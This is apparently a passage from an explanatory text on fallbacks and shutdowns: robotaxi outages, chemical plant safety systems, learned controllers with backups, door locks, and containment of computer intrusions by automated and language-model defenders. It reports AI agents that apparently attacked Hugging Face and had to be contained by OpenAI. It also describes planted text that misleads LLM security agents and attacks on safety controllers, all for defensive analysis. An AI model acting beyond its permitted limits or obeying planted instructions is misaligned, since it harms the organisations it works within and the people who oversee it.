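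On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo describes how its cars responded in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests and then a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. According to Fortune (2025), some stopped at intersections with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle and forced drivers to swerve around them.

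The figure of 7,000 shows that most of the equipment worked, but not how serious the delays were. A car may have waited a long time before crossing successfully, and Waymo does not say how many requests there were, how many staff were on duty or how long the waits lasted.

A hypothetical example shows how such a backlog can arise. Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, puts Waymo's Bay Area fleet at more than 800 cars. Everything else here is an assumption. Suppose that 800 cars are on the road, 20 people are on duty to handle their requests, and each request takes one person half a minute. The staff can then handle 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request an hour, or about 13 a minute for the fleet, so on average two thirds of the staff are free and cars rarely wait.

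Now the lights go out, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, the fleet would send nearly 80 requests a minute, about twice what the staff can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 40 requests a minute. Once the staff are fully occupied, the average time from request to answer settles at:

response time = (cars × time per request ÷ staff) − driving time between requests

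With these figures, the wait is (800 × 0.5 ÷ 20) − 10 = 10 minutes. Each car drives for ten minutes and then waits for ten, so at any moment half the fleet is stopped in the road, although no car has a fault. The staff is three times as large as an ordinary day requires, but it is overwhelmed because all the requests have the same cause.

If the operator doubles the fleet to 1,600 cars and keeps the same staff, the response time triples to 30 minutes. If it doubles the staff for the original fleet, or halves the number of requests per car, the average falls below a minute, assuming that requests arrive at random. Real delays could be worse than the formula suggests, because stationary cars get in each other's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. Staff who deal with each car separately may be unable to clear such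 a jam, because they have to free certain cars first.

During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It resumed service a day later. Its main technical fix was to reduce the number of confirmation requests, which it said it had introduced out of caution in its early days and was now adapting to its larger fleet. Software updates would tell cars about regional power outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". Waymo also promised to revise its emergency procedures and extend its training for first responders.

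In the calculation, reducing requests helps as much as adding staff, and it costs less. But each confirmation that Waymo removes might have caught a mistake. Whether the trade is a good one depends on how often staff used to overrule the cars, which Waymo has not published. Treating a dark intersection as a four-way stop also does not cover every situation. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections under manual control. The recall came after California had banned the cars from its freeways.

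Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, drew a different conclusion from the outage, telling the Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure that operators have backup capacity for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, want operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. The calculation supports them in one respect, since a staff large enough for a small fleet can be too small for a larger one. But Koopman gives an earthquake as an example of a harder test, and backup staff alone would not be enough if the earthquake also took down the mobile network.

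A car that waits for a person's answer therefore needs a rule for what to do if none comes. *Maxwait* deals with missing sensor data by capping the wait and then running a fault handler, which would work here too. The car could ask for confirmation before it reaches the intersection and pull over while it still has room if no answer arrives by a set deadline. Remote staff would then make the service smoother, but safety would not depend on them. UN Regulation No. 157 takes the same approach with a driver in the car. Because each of those cars has its own driver, a thousand simultaneous requests would not form a queue.

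If Wuhan's cars lost their connection, more remote staff would not have helped, because their instructions could not have reached the cars. Passengers had to rely on staff who came in person. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger who was told on screen that help would come within about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger reached customer service with the SOS button and was allowed to leave the car. HK01 relays two other passengers' accounts from another news outlet. The man whose car eventually drove to the shoulder said that his calls kept disconnecting, and he left only after police and an Apollo Go driver arrived. A woman stranded on an elevated road waited for staff, but none came, and a passing traffic officer helped her leave.

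Stranded cars may have to wait for road crews as well as for remote staff. If an operator has ten crews and each takes 20 minutes to reach and move a car, clearing a hundred cars takes 200 minutes. Shanghai's rules for automated vehicles, which took effect on 30 October 2026, require an operator to send staff to a stranded driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes. They also require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for up to three cars with approval. These details come from *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list whose compiler used language models and asks readers to check the official texts. With one officer for every three cars, the fleet in the earlier calculation would have about 267 remote staff instead of 20, and no lasting queue for remote help would form. A hundred stranded cars would still need many more road crews than an operator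 is likely to keep on standby.

Chinese regulators also reacted to Wuhan at national level. According to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, which 張 relays in *彭博︰百度旗下蘿蔔快跑大規模故障後 內地停發高級別自駕許可*, the authorities stopped issuing new permits for highly automated cars and ordered pilot cities to review safety. In July 2026, China issued its first mandatory safety standard for such systems, to take effect a year later. According to 凤凰网, the version submitted for approval in June required a car's onboard system to find a reasonable response when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

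On a call with investors in May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, mentioned "system and operational complexities that only emerge at larger scale" but did not name Wuhan, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He said that the company handled such situations with rigour and used them to strengthen its operations. In August, Apollo Go cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts. FintecDaily reported that by early September Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the stoppage or what it had changed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the cars would now leave the middle lane before they stop.

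## Shutting down factories and process plants

A chemical plant stays in one place, so its engineers can build the fallback into the pipework as a safety instrumented system, which shuts down part or all of the plant when a measurement crosses a set limit. A sensor measures the temperature, pressure or flow, a logic solver compares the reading with the limit, and a final element, usually a valve, carries out the shutdown. In many shutdown valves, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring. The spring closes the valve when the logic solver releases the air, or when the air supply or power fails.

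Engineers give the safety system its own sensor, logic and valve, even though the ordinary control system has the same kinds of parts and may regulate the same reactor. This helps the safety system keep working when the control system fails. If both systems relied on one temperature sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the control system would reduce the cooling and the safety system would never trip (start a shutdown). Separation also makes it harder for an intruder in the control network to disable the trip.

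The safety system is one of several layers of protection. Ordinary control keeps the reactor near its target temperature. If that fails, an alarm alerts an operator, who may be able to restore the cooling. If the temperature keeps rising, the safety system shuts off the feed. A relief valve, which needs neither a computer nor power, opens at a pressure above the trip point but below the pressure that would burst the vessel.

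Engineers estimate the combined protection by multiplying the failure rate of the equipment by the probability that each protective layer fails. Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the safety system and the relief valve each fail once in every hundred times they are needed. The vessel would then burst about once in a million years. Standards use such failure probabilities to assign safety functions a safety integrity level. But the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the original fault is instead a sensor that sticks once in ten years, and the control, alarm and safety system all share that sensor, only the relief valve remains and the estimate becomes once in a thousand years.

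The operator's layer can be weaker than it looks. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*, the control system at this Romanian refinery used to produce more than two million alarms a month, or about 46 a minute. Emerson, which supplied software to clean up the alarms, says the monthly total fell below 50,000 and alarm rates now meet industry guidance. That guidance allows an operator one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, or 4,320 in a 30-day month. At 50,000 alarms a month, the refinery would meet it only if about a dozen operator posts shared them evenly.

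### A reactor that overheats

All numbers in this example are illustrative. A reactor holds 10 tonnes of liquid at 120 °C. A pump feeds in a reactant at 2.5 kilograms per second, and each kilogram releases 1 megajoule of heat as it reacts. Above 180 °C the liquid starts to decompose and produces gas faster than the relief valve can vent it. Heating the contents by one degree takes 25 megajoules, so if the cooling fails, the temperature rises by 0.1 degrees per second and reaches 180 °C in ten minutes.

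The safety system can close the feed valve, but the reactor keeps heating up afterwards because some of the reactant in the vessel has not reacted yet. More flows in while the safety system responds:

| Source of further heating | Reactant | Temperature rise |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the vessel | 500 kg | 20 degrees |
| Flows in while the sensor's metal sleeve warms up (20 s) | 50 kg | 2 degrees |
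| Flows in while the logic decides (1 s) and the valve closes (9 s) | 25 kg | 1 degree |

The contents can therefore heat up by another 23 degrees after crossing the trip point. With a margin of 7 degrees for errors in these estimates, the trip point must be no higher than 180 − 23 − 7 = 150 °C. The logic solver must act by the time the liquid reaches 159 °C, which is still 21 degrees below the limit.

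A faster valve would hardly help. Halving its closing time keeps out about 11 kilograms of reactant, enough to heat the reactor by less than half a degree. Unreacted material already in the vessel matters far more, and it can build up if the reactor is too cold when the feed starts. With 1,000 kilograms of it, the trip point falls to 130 °C, so close to the operating temperature that ordinary fluctuations might cause a shutdown. With 1,500 kilograms, the trip point falls to 110 °C, which is below the operating temperature. Closing the feed then no longer works as a fallback, and the plant would need another, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. Engineers can also prevent the build-up by adding a second trip that stops the feed when the reactor is too cold.

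Even a successful trip could leave the reactor at 173 °C without cooling. Some liquids decompose slowly even below their nominal limit, which heats them further. If this one does, closing the valve only delays overheating, and the operators must restore cooling to keep the reactor safe.

### Shutdowns in several steps

Cutting all power to a factory can create a new hazard, because some of the equipment keeps hazards under control. For example, heat-treatment plants fill some furnaces with hydrogen to protect hot metal from oxidation. If the heating and the gas supply both stop, the remaining gas cools and contracts, and the furnace can draw in air and form an explosive mixture. Operators therefore have to keep air out and flush the furnace with nitrogen before it cools.

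If the gases mix evenly, flushing the furnace with one furnace volume of nitrogen cuts the hydrogen concentration to about 37% of its previous level. Getting from pure hydrogen to 2%, half the minimum concentration at which it can burn in air, takes ln(50), or about 3.9, furnace volumes. A furnace of 10 cubic metres with a nitrogen flow of 1 cubic metre per minute needs about 39 minutes. The nitrogen supply and its valves have to work throughout, even in a power cut.

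Other machines also need to stop some functions immediately and keep others running. A 3D printer that melts fine metal powder with a laser can switch the laser off at once, much like a category 0 stop, but it should keep the chamber filled with argon until the powder is cool, because hot titanium or aluminium powder can burn in air. In a chemical bath, acid keeps attacking metal parts when the conveyor stops, so the line has to lift the parts out and keep its extraction fans running. A semiconductor tool that uses toxic or self-igniting gases must close the gas supply first and keep its pumps and exhaust treatment running while it flushes the pipes.

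Oil and gas plants have well-established shutdown sequences. In a fire, the shutdown system first closes valves that divide the plant into sections. It then opens blowdown valves, which release gas from the affected sections to a flare. Heat weakens steel vessels, and lowering the pressure makes them less likely to burst. A typical target is to bring the pressure below half the design pressure or 7 bar, whichever is lower, within 15 minutes. If every section released its gas at once, the flow could exceed what the flare can burn, so engineers may delay the release from some sections.

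Such a delay uses up the available time. Suppose three sections start at 14 bar and each initially releases gas at 100 tonnes per hour, with both pressure and flow halving every five minutes. The flare can burn 180 tonnes per hour. Opening all three sections together would send it 300. Opening them five minutes apart keeps the peak at 175, but the last section reaches 7 bar only at the 15-minute limit. A fourth section, opened another five minutes later, would overload the flare and miss that limit.

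### What learned controllers fall back to

A power network that supplies a hospital, like an aircraft in flight, cannot fall back by stopping. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (2022), an earlier version of the microgrid study from the first section, Damare, Roy and colleagues tested a backup that keeps the power on. They later named the design Bb-Simplex. The simulated network had solar panels and, in some runs, a diesel generator and a battery. The main controller, which had to keep the solar panels' output within 3% of 480 volts, was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage and frequency to the load.

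The switching rule uses a barrier certificate, a formula that assigns a number *h* to every state of the network. *h* is negative in all unsafe states, and the engineers prove that the backup never lets it fall from positive to negative, so every state with a positive *h* belongs to the recoverable set. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the decision module estimates what *h* would be one control period later if the neural network's command went through. It subtracts the largest error the estimate could have and switches to the backup if the result is zero or less. It also switches if the voltage or another quantity could leave its permitted range within that period. The module only has to evaluate polynomials, which is much faster than computing all the reachable states.

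To see whether the rule switched too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the backup took over at 492.1 volts on average, below the limit of 494.4, and about 9 milliseconds before a violation would have occurred. The trained network never triggered the backup in normal runs. It also performed better than the droop controller, bringing the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds instead of 102.3 in the simplest configuration. The researchers then searched 100,000 starting states for small disturbances that would mislead the network, and found between five and eight for each configuration. Every one caused a violation when the network ran alone, but the backup prevented them all.

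The neural network ran on a computer off campus, and its commands arrived one control period late. The decision module and the backup ran inside the simulator, so this delay did not slow the switch. A real installation should likewise keep the fallback local. The proof also depends on a mathematical model of the electrical network. In the simplest configuration, the model's voltage differed from the simulator's by at most 0.08%, well within the 0.46% margin that remained when the backup took over. A physical network could differ more. The later version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, allows for an inexact model if engineers can bound its error.

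Learned controllers have run real cooling plants with a simpler fallback. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials by DeepMind, Google and the building equipment company Trane on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller used ten neural networks to predict the effects of up to 100,000 combinations of settings. It discarded those likely to break any of 24 limits on quantities such as water temperature, with an extra margin where the networks disagreed. It then usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use.

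The fallback was the plant's existing rule-based controller, which ran the plant until an operator switched on the learned controller. It took over again automatically if the learned controller exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no acceptable settings. Engineers could also switch back by hand. Several times, the learned controller found no acceptable settings because the limits contradicted each other, as building managers had never had to write them down so precisely.

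The two controllers ran the plants on alternate days for three months. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the rule-based one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field experiments, not a broad rollout. The fallback can wait until a limit has been exceeded, which suits buildings because a slightly warm clinic has time to recover. In the reactor example, however, the temperature would rise by 30 degrees in a single five-minute cycle.

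Luo and colleagues also found that the learned controller compensated for a faulty sensor. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F too high, so the controller set that chiller to 47 °F to get water at the permitted maximum of 45 °F. This saved energy because the limit applied to the main sensor's reading, which was assumed to be correct. If the main sensor had been wrong, the same strategy could have pushed the actual water temperature past the limit. A safety system with its own sensor would protect against this.

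Chemical companies have gone further but published less about their fallbacks. In early 2022, Yokogawa and JSR let reinforcement learning run a distillation column for 35 days. Conventional automation had not been able to control the column, and operators had done it by hand, according to Mynavi News' *横河電機とJSR、AIで化学プラントを35日間自動制御することに成功* (2022). After nearly a year of further operation, the plant adopted the controller for regular use, using 40% less steam than under manual control, according to IoT Mesh's *Erfolgreicher regulärer Einsatz der Yokogawa-KI-Steuerung bei ENEOS Materials*. If the operators are still the fallback, they may have to take over a difficult job they no longer practise.

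Yokogawa (2025) later announced that several learned controllers were running gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. It reported that they had cut the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) by 10% to 15%, though the evaluation was still under way. The company trained the controllers in a simulator before connecting them to the existing control system. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* adds that the plant's safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact. An automatic shutdown would therefore still work if a learned controller failed, but neither account explains what would then keep the process running.

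Evonik avoids that question at its chemical plants in Marl and Antwerp by using learned models only to recommend settings. Operators review the recommendations before acting on them, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. If the model fails, the plant keeps its current settings. However, Evonik is developing ways to send the results to the control system automatically.

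### False trips and missed trips

An unnecessary shutdown can ruin a batch of product or halt production for days. It also forces a restart, during which temperatures and flows pass through ranges that the plant normally avoids. Operators may have to bypass some trips during startup because a low-flow trip, for example, would stop a pump before it got going. A missed trip can destroy the plant and kill people. Engineers can reduce both risks by using several sensors and choosing how many must agree to trigger a shutdown. The table illustrates this with hypothetical sensors that each miss one emergency in a hundred and give a false signal once in ten years, assuming that failures are independent and repairs take a day.

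| Sensors needed for a trip | Missed emergencies | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1 in 100 | once in 10 years |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | once in 5 years |
| Both of two | 1 in 50 | once in 18,000 years |
| Any two of three | 1 in 3,400 | once in 6,000 years |

Suppose a false trip costs $500,000, a missed trip costs $200 million, and a real emergency occurs once in ten years. Expected losses are then $250,000 a year with a single sensor. With two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, they are about $102,000, nearly all from false trips. With three sensors, two of which must agree, they fall to about $6,000, so the third sensor easily pays for itself. The true benefit is smaller because real sensors share causes of failure, such as a bad calibration. The calculation also leaves out deaths and injuries, which make missed trips even worse.

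False trips can also lead to missed emergencies, because operators who lose patience with a trip may bypass it. A trip that is bypassed for 18 days a year will miss about one emergency in twenty, however good its sensors are. To stay protected, a plant therefore has to treat a false trip as a fault to repair, and limit and record every bypass.

Valves present a similar conflict. A shutdown valve may stay open for years, and if it sticks, nobody notices until it has to close. A full test stops production, so many plants wait for planned maintenance. If a valve develops such a fault once in 50 years on average and the plant tests it every four years, it will fail in about 4% of emergencies. Operators can also partly close the valve while the plant is running. If they do this every month and this partial test finds 70% of faults, the figure falls to about 1.3%. But the partial test can accidentally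 trigger a shutdown, and some plants install the equipment for it but don't use it.

Switching unnecessarily to a backup controller does much less harm than shutting down unnecessarily. In the microgrid simulations, the neural network regained control within about 0.06 seconds on average, and the cooling plants lost only some energy savings while the old rules ran them. Engineers can therefore make that switch sensitive and reserve the shutdown for faults that the backup cannot handle. This should make trips rarer without moving the trip point. Raising the reactor's trip point from 150 to 155 °C would also avoid some false trips, but it would cut the margin from 70 seconds to 20.

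## Containing intrusions and securing buildings

A shutdown valve normally has one safe position, but a locked door can have two. It should open in a fire to let people out and stay shut in a burglary. When the power fails, an electric lock must either unlock or stay locked, whatever caused the failure.

### Locks without power

A fail-safe lock needs power to stay locked, so it unlocks in a power cut, while a fail-secure lock needs power to unlock, so it stays locked. The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* defines the terms this way. "Safe" refers only to people who need to get through. For example, a pharmacy with a fail-safe lock on its storeroom would leave its drugs unprotected in a power cut.

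Fail-secure locks protect property and usually don't trap anyone. On a door with a push bar, a person inside can still leave by pressing the bar, as Locksmith Ledger's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* explains. Magnetic locks are harder to make safe because they have no latch for a handle to release. An electromagnet holds the door shut until the current stops.

US codes put people first in such cases. The door hardware website iDigHardware (2024) quotes a rule from the 2021 International Building Code: "Loss of power to the electrical locking system automatically unlocks the door." The code has similar wording for several other kinds of electric lock. A backup battery can keep a door locked through a power cut, but Security Sales & Integration's *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System* counts a failed battery as a loss of power too.

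Doors that hold back fire have to stay latched even when they are unlocked. People fleeing down a smoky staircase may need to get back onto another floor, so a fail-safe lock on a stairwell door lets them turn the handle once the fire alarm has cut the lock's power. The latch keeps the door closed until they do. An electric strike instead releases the latch from the door frame. If it did this during a fire, the door could swing open, so strikes on fire doors have to be fail-secure, as Campus Safety's *The Lowdown on Codes for Electrified Locks in Healthcare Facilities* (2015) notes.

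Delayed exit doors are a compromise between security and escape. When somebody pushes the door, it stays locked for 15 seconds, or 30 in some cases, and then opens. A guard walking at 1.6 metres per second can cover 24 metres in 15 seconds, which may be enough to stop a shoplifter. According to iDigHardware, the lock must release immediately if the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. People fleeing a danger that sets off no alarm, such as an armed attacker, still have to wait. Some hospital units keep exits locked until staff, the fire alarm or a power failure releases them, because patients could come to harm outside. In an emergency that triggers neither automatic release, patients depend on staff to let them out.

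### How fast intruders spread

A computer intruder usually gets into one machine first, for instance with a stolen password, and then uses that machine to reach others. To contain the intrusion, a security team isolates the first machine by cutting its network connections. The deadline is the moment the intruder reaches a second machine, because isolating the first then no longer confines the damage. The time budget starts with the break-in, so detection uses up part of it.

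CrowdStrike (2026), which sells detection and response software, uses "breakout time" for the time between an intruder breaking in and spreading to other systems. In criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the shortest was 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026) found an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of 4 minutes. It also reports that organisations can contain threats within 4 minutes using automation, compared with 16 hours by hand. However, it describes the 16 hours once as a maximum and once as an average, and does not say when the 4 minutes start. ReliaQuest sells such automation.

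Both companies benefit if attacks look fast, and neither can count intrusions that nobody detected. Still, the two competitors' averages are within five minutes of each other, so half an hour is a reasonable estimate for a typical criminal intrusion. But the average is the wrong figure to design for, as it was for the robot arm. Containment 4 minutes after a break-in would stop the average intruder, but it would take as long as ReliaQuest's fastest intrusion and about nine times as long as CrowdStrike's.

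An intruder can also do harm before spreading. CrowdStrike describes an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of the break-in. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives 72 minutes from break-in to data theft for its fastest cases. These times depend heavily on which cases each company handles. A business that fears theft more than spread needs an earlier deadline for containing an intrusion.

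Detection can take far longer than the whole time budget, in which case isolating a machine within 4 minutes of detection achieves little. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days in the cases investigated in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. That is nearly 700 times CrowdStrike's average breakout time. In 48% of investigations, the first evidence came from outside the organisation. Victims are more likely to call Mandiant when their own defences have failed, so the median for all intrusions may be shorter.

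Kutscher also reports that the median time between one criminal group gaining access and a second group taking over was 22 seconds, down from more than 8 hours in 2022. This handover time is different from breakout time. He concludes that security teams should treat routine malware alerts as urgent. Isolation would then happen sooner, but on weaker evidence.

Industrial sites often take days to contain intrusions. In the SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), organisations that run industrial equipment detected nearly half of their incidents within 24 hours and contained 60% within 48 hours, though a SANS Institute web page puts the containment figure at 55%. Four in ten incidents disrupted operations.

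A team also has to know what to isolate. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. The attack had been over for a week by then, so containment could prevent only further harm. These dates don't include when either company first noticed a problem, so the delay can't be divided between detecting the attack and finding its source.

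### Prepared isolation and improvised responses

Microsoft sells isolation software called automatic attack disruption, which combines signals from computers, accounts and email. Once it detects an attack with high confidence, it identifies the machines and accounts the intruder controls and contains or disables them. Learned models help with detection, but the response comes from a set of prepared actions. According to the news aggregator daily.dev, isolation blocks most of a machine's traffic but leaves its connection to the security service open, so staff can still investigate the machine and release it.

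Much of the preparation is deciding which machines the software may isolate. Microsoft's instructions describe how administrators can let it isolate one group of machines automatically and exclude another. In a preview version, full automatic isolation covers only employees' workstations, according to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*. It excludes servers and critical equipment, where a mistake would affect many people at once.

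Prepared responses work best against attacks that someone foresaw. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a complete detection system on a simulated network modelled on Google's. The system found 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had held back while tuning it. Although the system included a language model, fixed rules did most of the detection.

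That weakness is the main argument for letting a learned model compose the response. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) describes a system in which a language model reads a response plan written in ordinary language and adjusts its actions as results come in. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026), a language-model agent recovered from simulated incidents 23% faster than the systems it was compared with. However, those were only other language models, and the researchers say their evaluation needs more realistic timings.

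Speed is less of an obstacle here than it was for the robot arm. Canale's language models took between 0.9 and 6 seconds to assess an alert, a small fraction of half an hour. Ten such steps in a row would take at most a minute, though a full minute would be too long for a 27-second breakout. The larger problem is that the models isolate the wrong things.

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured this in a simulator. A language model played the defender, reading logs, alerts and emails while an attacker advanced from a phishing email towards data theft. The defender had 15 steps per incident and could isolate machines, block internet domains and reset accounts. Barnes ran four models from 2025 on 40 incidents each. The table converts the paper's percentages into counts.

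| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Share of its responses with a wrong action | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% | 9.0 |

Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they usually also acted against something healthy. Roughly three in ten of their actions were wrong. They took about half or more of their actions without first looking up trustworthy evidence about the target.

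Barnes credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with some restraint because its error rate across all incidents was 45%, compared with 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Most of that difference comes from how seldom Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted. It took no containment action in 15 of the 40 incidents, and when it did respond, it made a mistake in 72% of cases. It also acted late, spending about 70% of the incident investigating, while GPT-5.2 typically acted before the attacker spread to other machines.

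These rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary day, because Barnes planted misleading instructions in every scenario. Newer models may also do better. He did not run a prepared playbook on the same incidents, so the experiment does not show whether a playbook would have made fewer mistakes. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on copies of ten compromised machines. The models reliably found problems that an alert had flagged but struggled to find silent intrusions, and none fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine.

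Mistaken isolations can outnumber correct ones even if the software catches every attack, because attacks are rare. For example, if a company's software isolates two healthy machines a day and catches the one attack the company suffers each week, 14 of its 15 weekly isolations would be wrong. A buyer can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing how often attacks occur. The company could let the software act alone only in the clearest cases and have a person review the rest, although each review uses some of the time budget.

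### Isolating a healthy machine

When security software isolates an office computer by mistake, somebody loses an hour or two of work. Mistakenly isolating a computer that controls a physical process can be much more serious. Suppose the software wrongly isolates the server that regulates the cooling of the reactor in the previous section, and the cooling stops. The reactor reaches its trip point in five minutes and would reach its danger limit in ten. trackr.live's discussion of mistakes describes a hypothetical user who cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes, which is nine times as long as the reactor would take to reach its danger limit.

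The safety instrumented system should still close the feed valve in time, so the mistake would end in a costly shutdown. If the software instead isolated the computer that displays the alarms, the process would keep running but operators would no longer see a fault developing. If operators miss alarms as often as estimated earlier, explosions would be ten times as likely while that computer was isolated.

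If an intruder gets into a factory's office network, the factory can disconnect it from the plant network to keep the intruder out, while local controllers keep the process running. This works only if the controllers need nothing from the office network, so engineers have to test the disconnection before an attack. If the intruder is already inside the plant network, operators may have to bring the process to a safe state before anyone isolates the machines that control it.

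### Attacks on the fallback

Security systems face adversaries as well as accidental failures, and an adversary can look for the fallback and plan around it. A burglar who knows that a door is fail-safe can unlock it by cutting its power or setting off the fire alarm. The building code still requires the door to open, so the owner needs to protect the property in another way, such as with a guard or a second locked room inside.

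Intruders can similarly turn automatic isolation against its owner. According to daily.dev, a SANS Institute researcher showed that false signs of an attack could make Microsoft's software disable an organisation's accounts, including its administrators' accounts. Language models give intruders another opening because they have to read text that the attacker wrote. In Barnes's simulator, the most effective kind of planted text influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of incidents. Limiting how many machines the software may isolate at once and giving staff a separate way to release them would reduce the damage.

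Other attackers try to stop the fallback from starting. In Canale's tests, a language model that screened alerts removed 90% of the false ones but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks it screened. It dismissed more when attackers planted innocent explanations in the data. Canale then added a fixed rule that sent the most serious alerts straight to human analysts, so 80% of detected attacks reached them regardless of the model's output. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in the first three simulated networks, and four in three new ones. As in Simplex, the fixed rule limits the harm an unreliable model can do, but the model can still dismiss attacks that the rule doesn't cover.

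Companies rely on backups to restore their data after an intrusion, but Kutscher reports that in 2025 ransomware groups deleted backups and attacked the systems needed for recovery. He recommends separating backups from the company's ordinary accounts and storing them in a form that nobody can alter.

In the Triton attack of 2017, intruders broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached the controllers of its safety instrumented system. They tried to install software that could have let them change or disable the safety functions. Some controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. The controllers' fallback worked even though the attackers had already got past the barriers meant to protect it.

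Triton also shows that protective layers with separate equipment may not be independent, because an intruder who controls several of them can make them fail on the same day. To be independent, as safety standards require, the layers therefore need separate access as well as separate equipment. Such an intruder still cannot switch off a mechanical relief valve remotely.

### Government advice on AI in industrial plants

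On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance for operators of critical infrastructure. They included CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from Australia, Britain and Germany. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers learned models in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

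The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for this switch, such as a minimum level of model performance. Their safety procedures and emergency plans should also cover how the model could fail and how to bypass or replace it. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants because they can be unreliable and produce false information.

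The guidance also covers false alarms, which can cause unnecessary downtime or even safety incidents. Operators should compare the number of false alarms from a model with the number of real events, as in the example above, where 14 out of 15 isolations were wrong. The agencies prefer designs that send data from the plant network to the model without giving the model permanent access to the network. An intruder who took over the model would then have no easy way to reach the controllers.

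The advice is voluntary, and it leaves operators to work out how quickly they must return to conventional control. The agencies warn that AI may be too slow for some industrial processes, and that staff who rely on it can lose the skills to run equipment by hand. If operators need 20 minutes to take over a reactor that overheats in ten, the plant needs an automatic fallback.

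## Checking a backup manoeuvre and deciding when to switch

To start a fallback before its deadline, the monitor must be able to check many times a second whether the system would reach a safe state, without harm on the way, if the backup controller took over now or a moment from now. Engineers have developed several tests for this, mostly for robots, cars and aircraft. These tests differ in how long they leave the main controller in charge and in how much of the calculation can be done in advance.

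### What the test has to prove

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the recoverable set using two regions. In the safe region, the system breaks no safety limit. Inside it is a smaller end region, where the backup can keep the system indefinitely. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, keeps the system in the safe region throughout and brings it to the end region within a fixed time *T*.

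For the warehouse robot, the state consists of its speed and its distance from the person. The backup manoeuvre brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and the end region contains the states in which the robot has stopped before reaching the person. From 2 metres per second, braking takes one second and 1 metre, so the state is recoverable if the gap is at least 1 metre and *T* is at least one second. If the monitor simulated only half a second of braking, it could not certify any speed above 1 metre per second. A longer simulation enlarges the recoverable set but takes more computing time.

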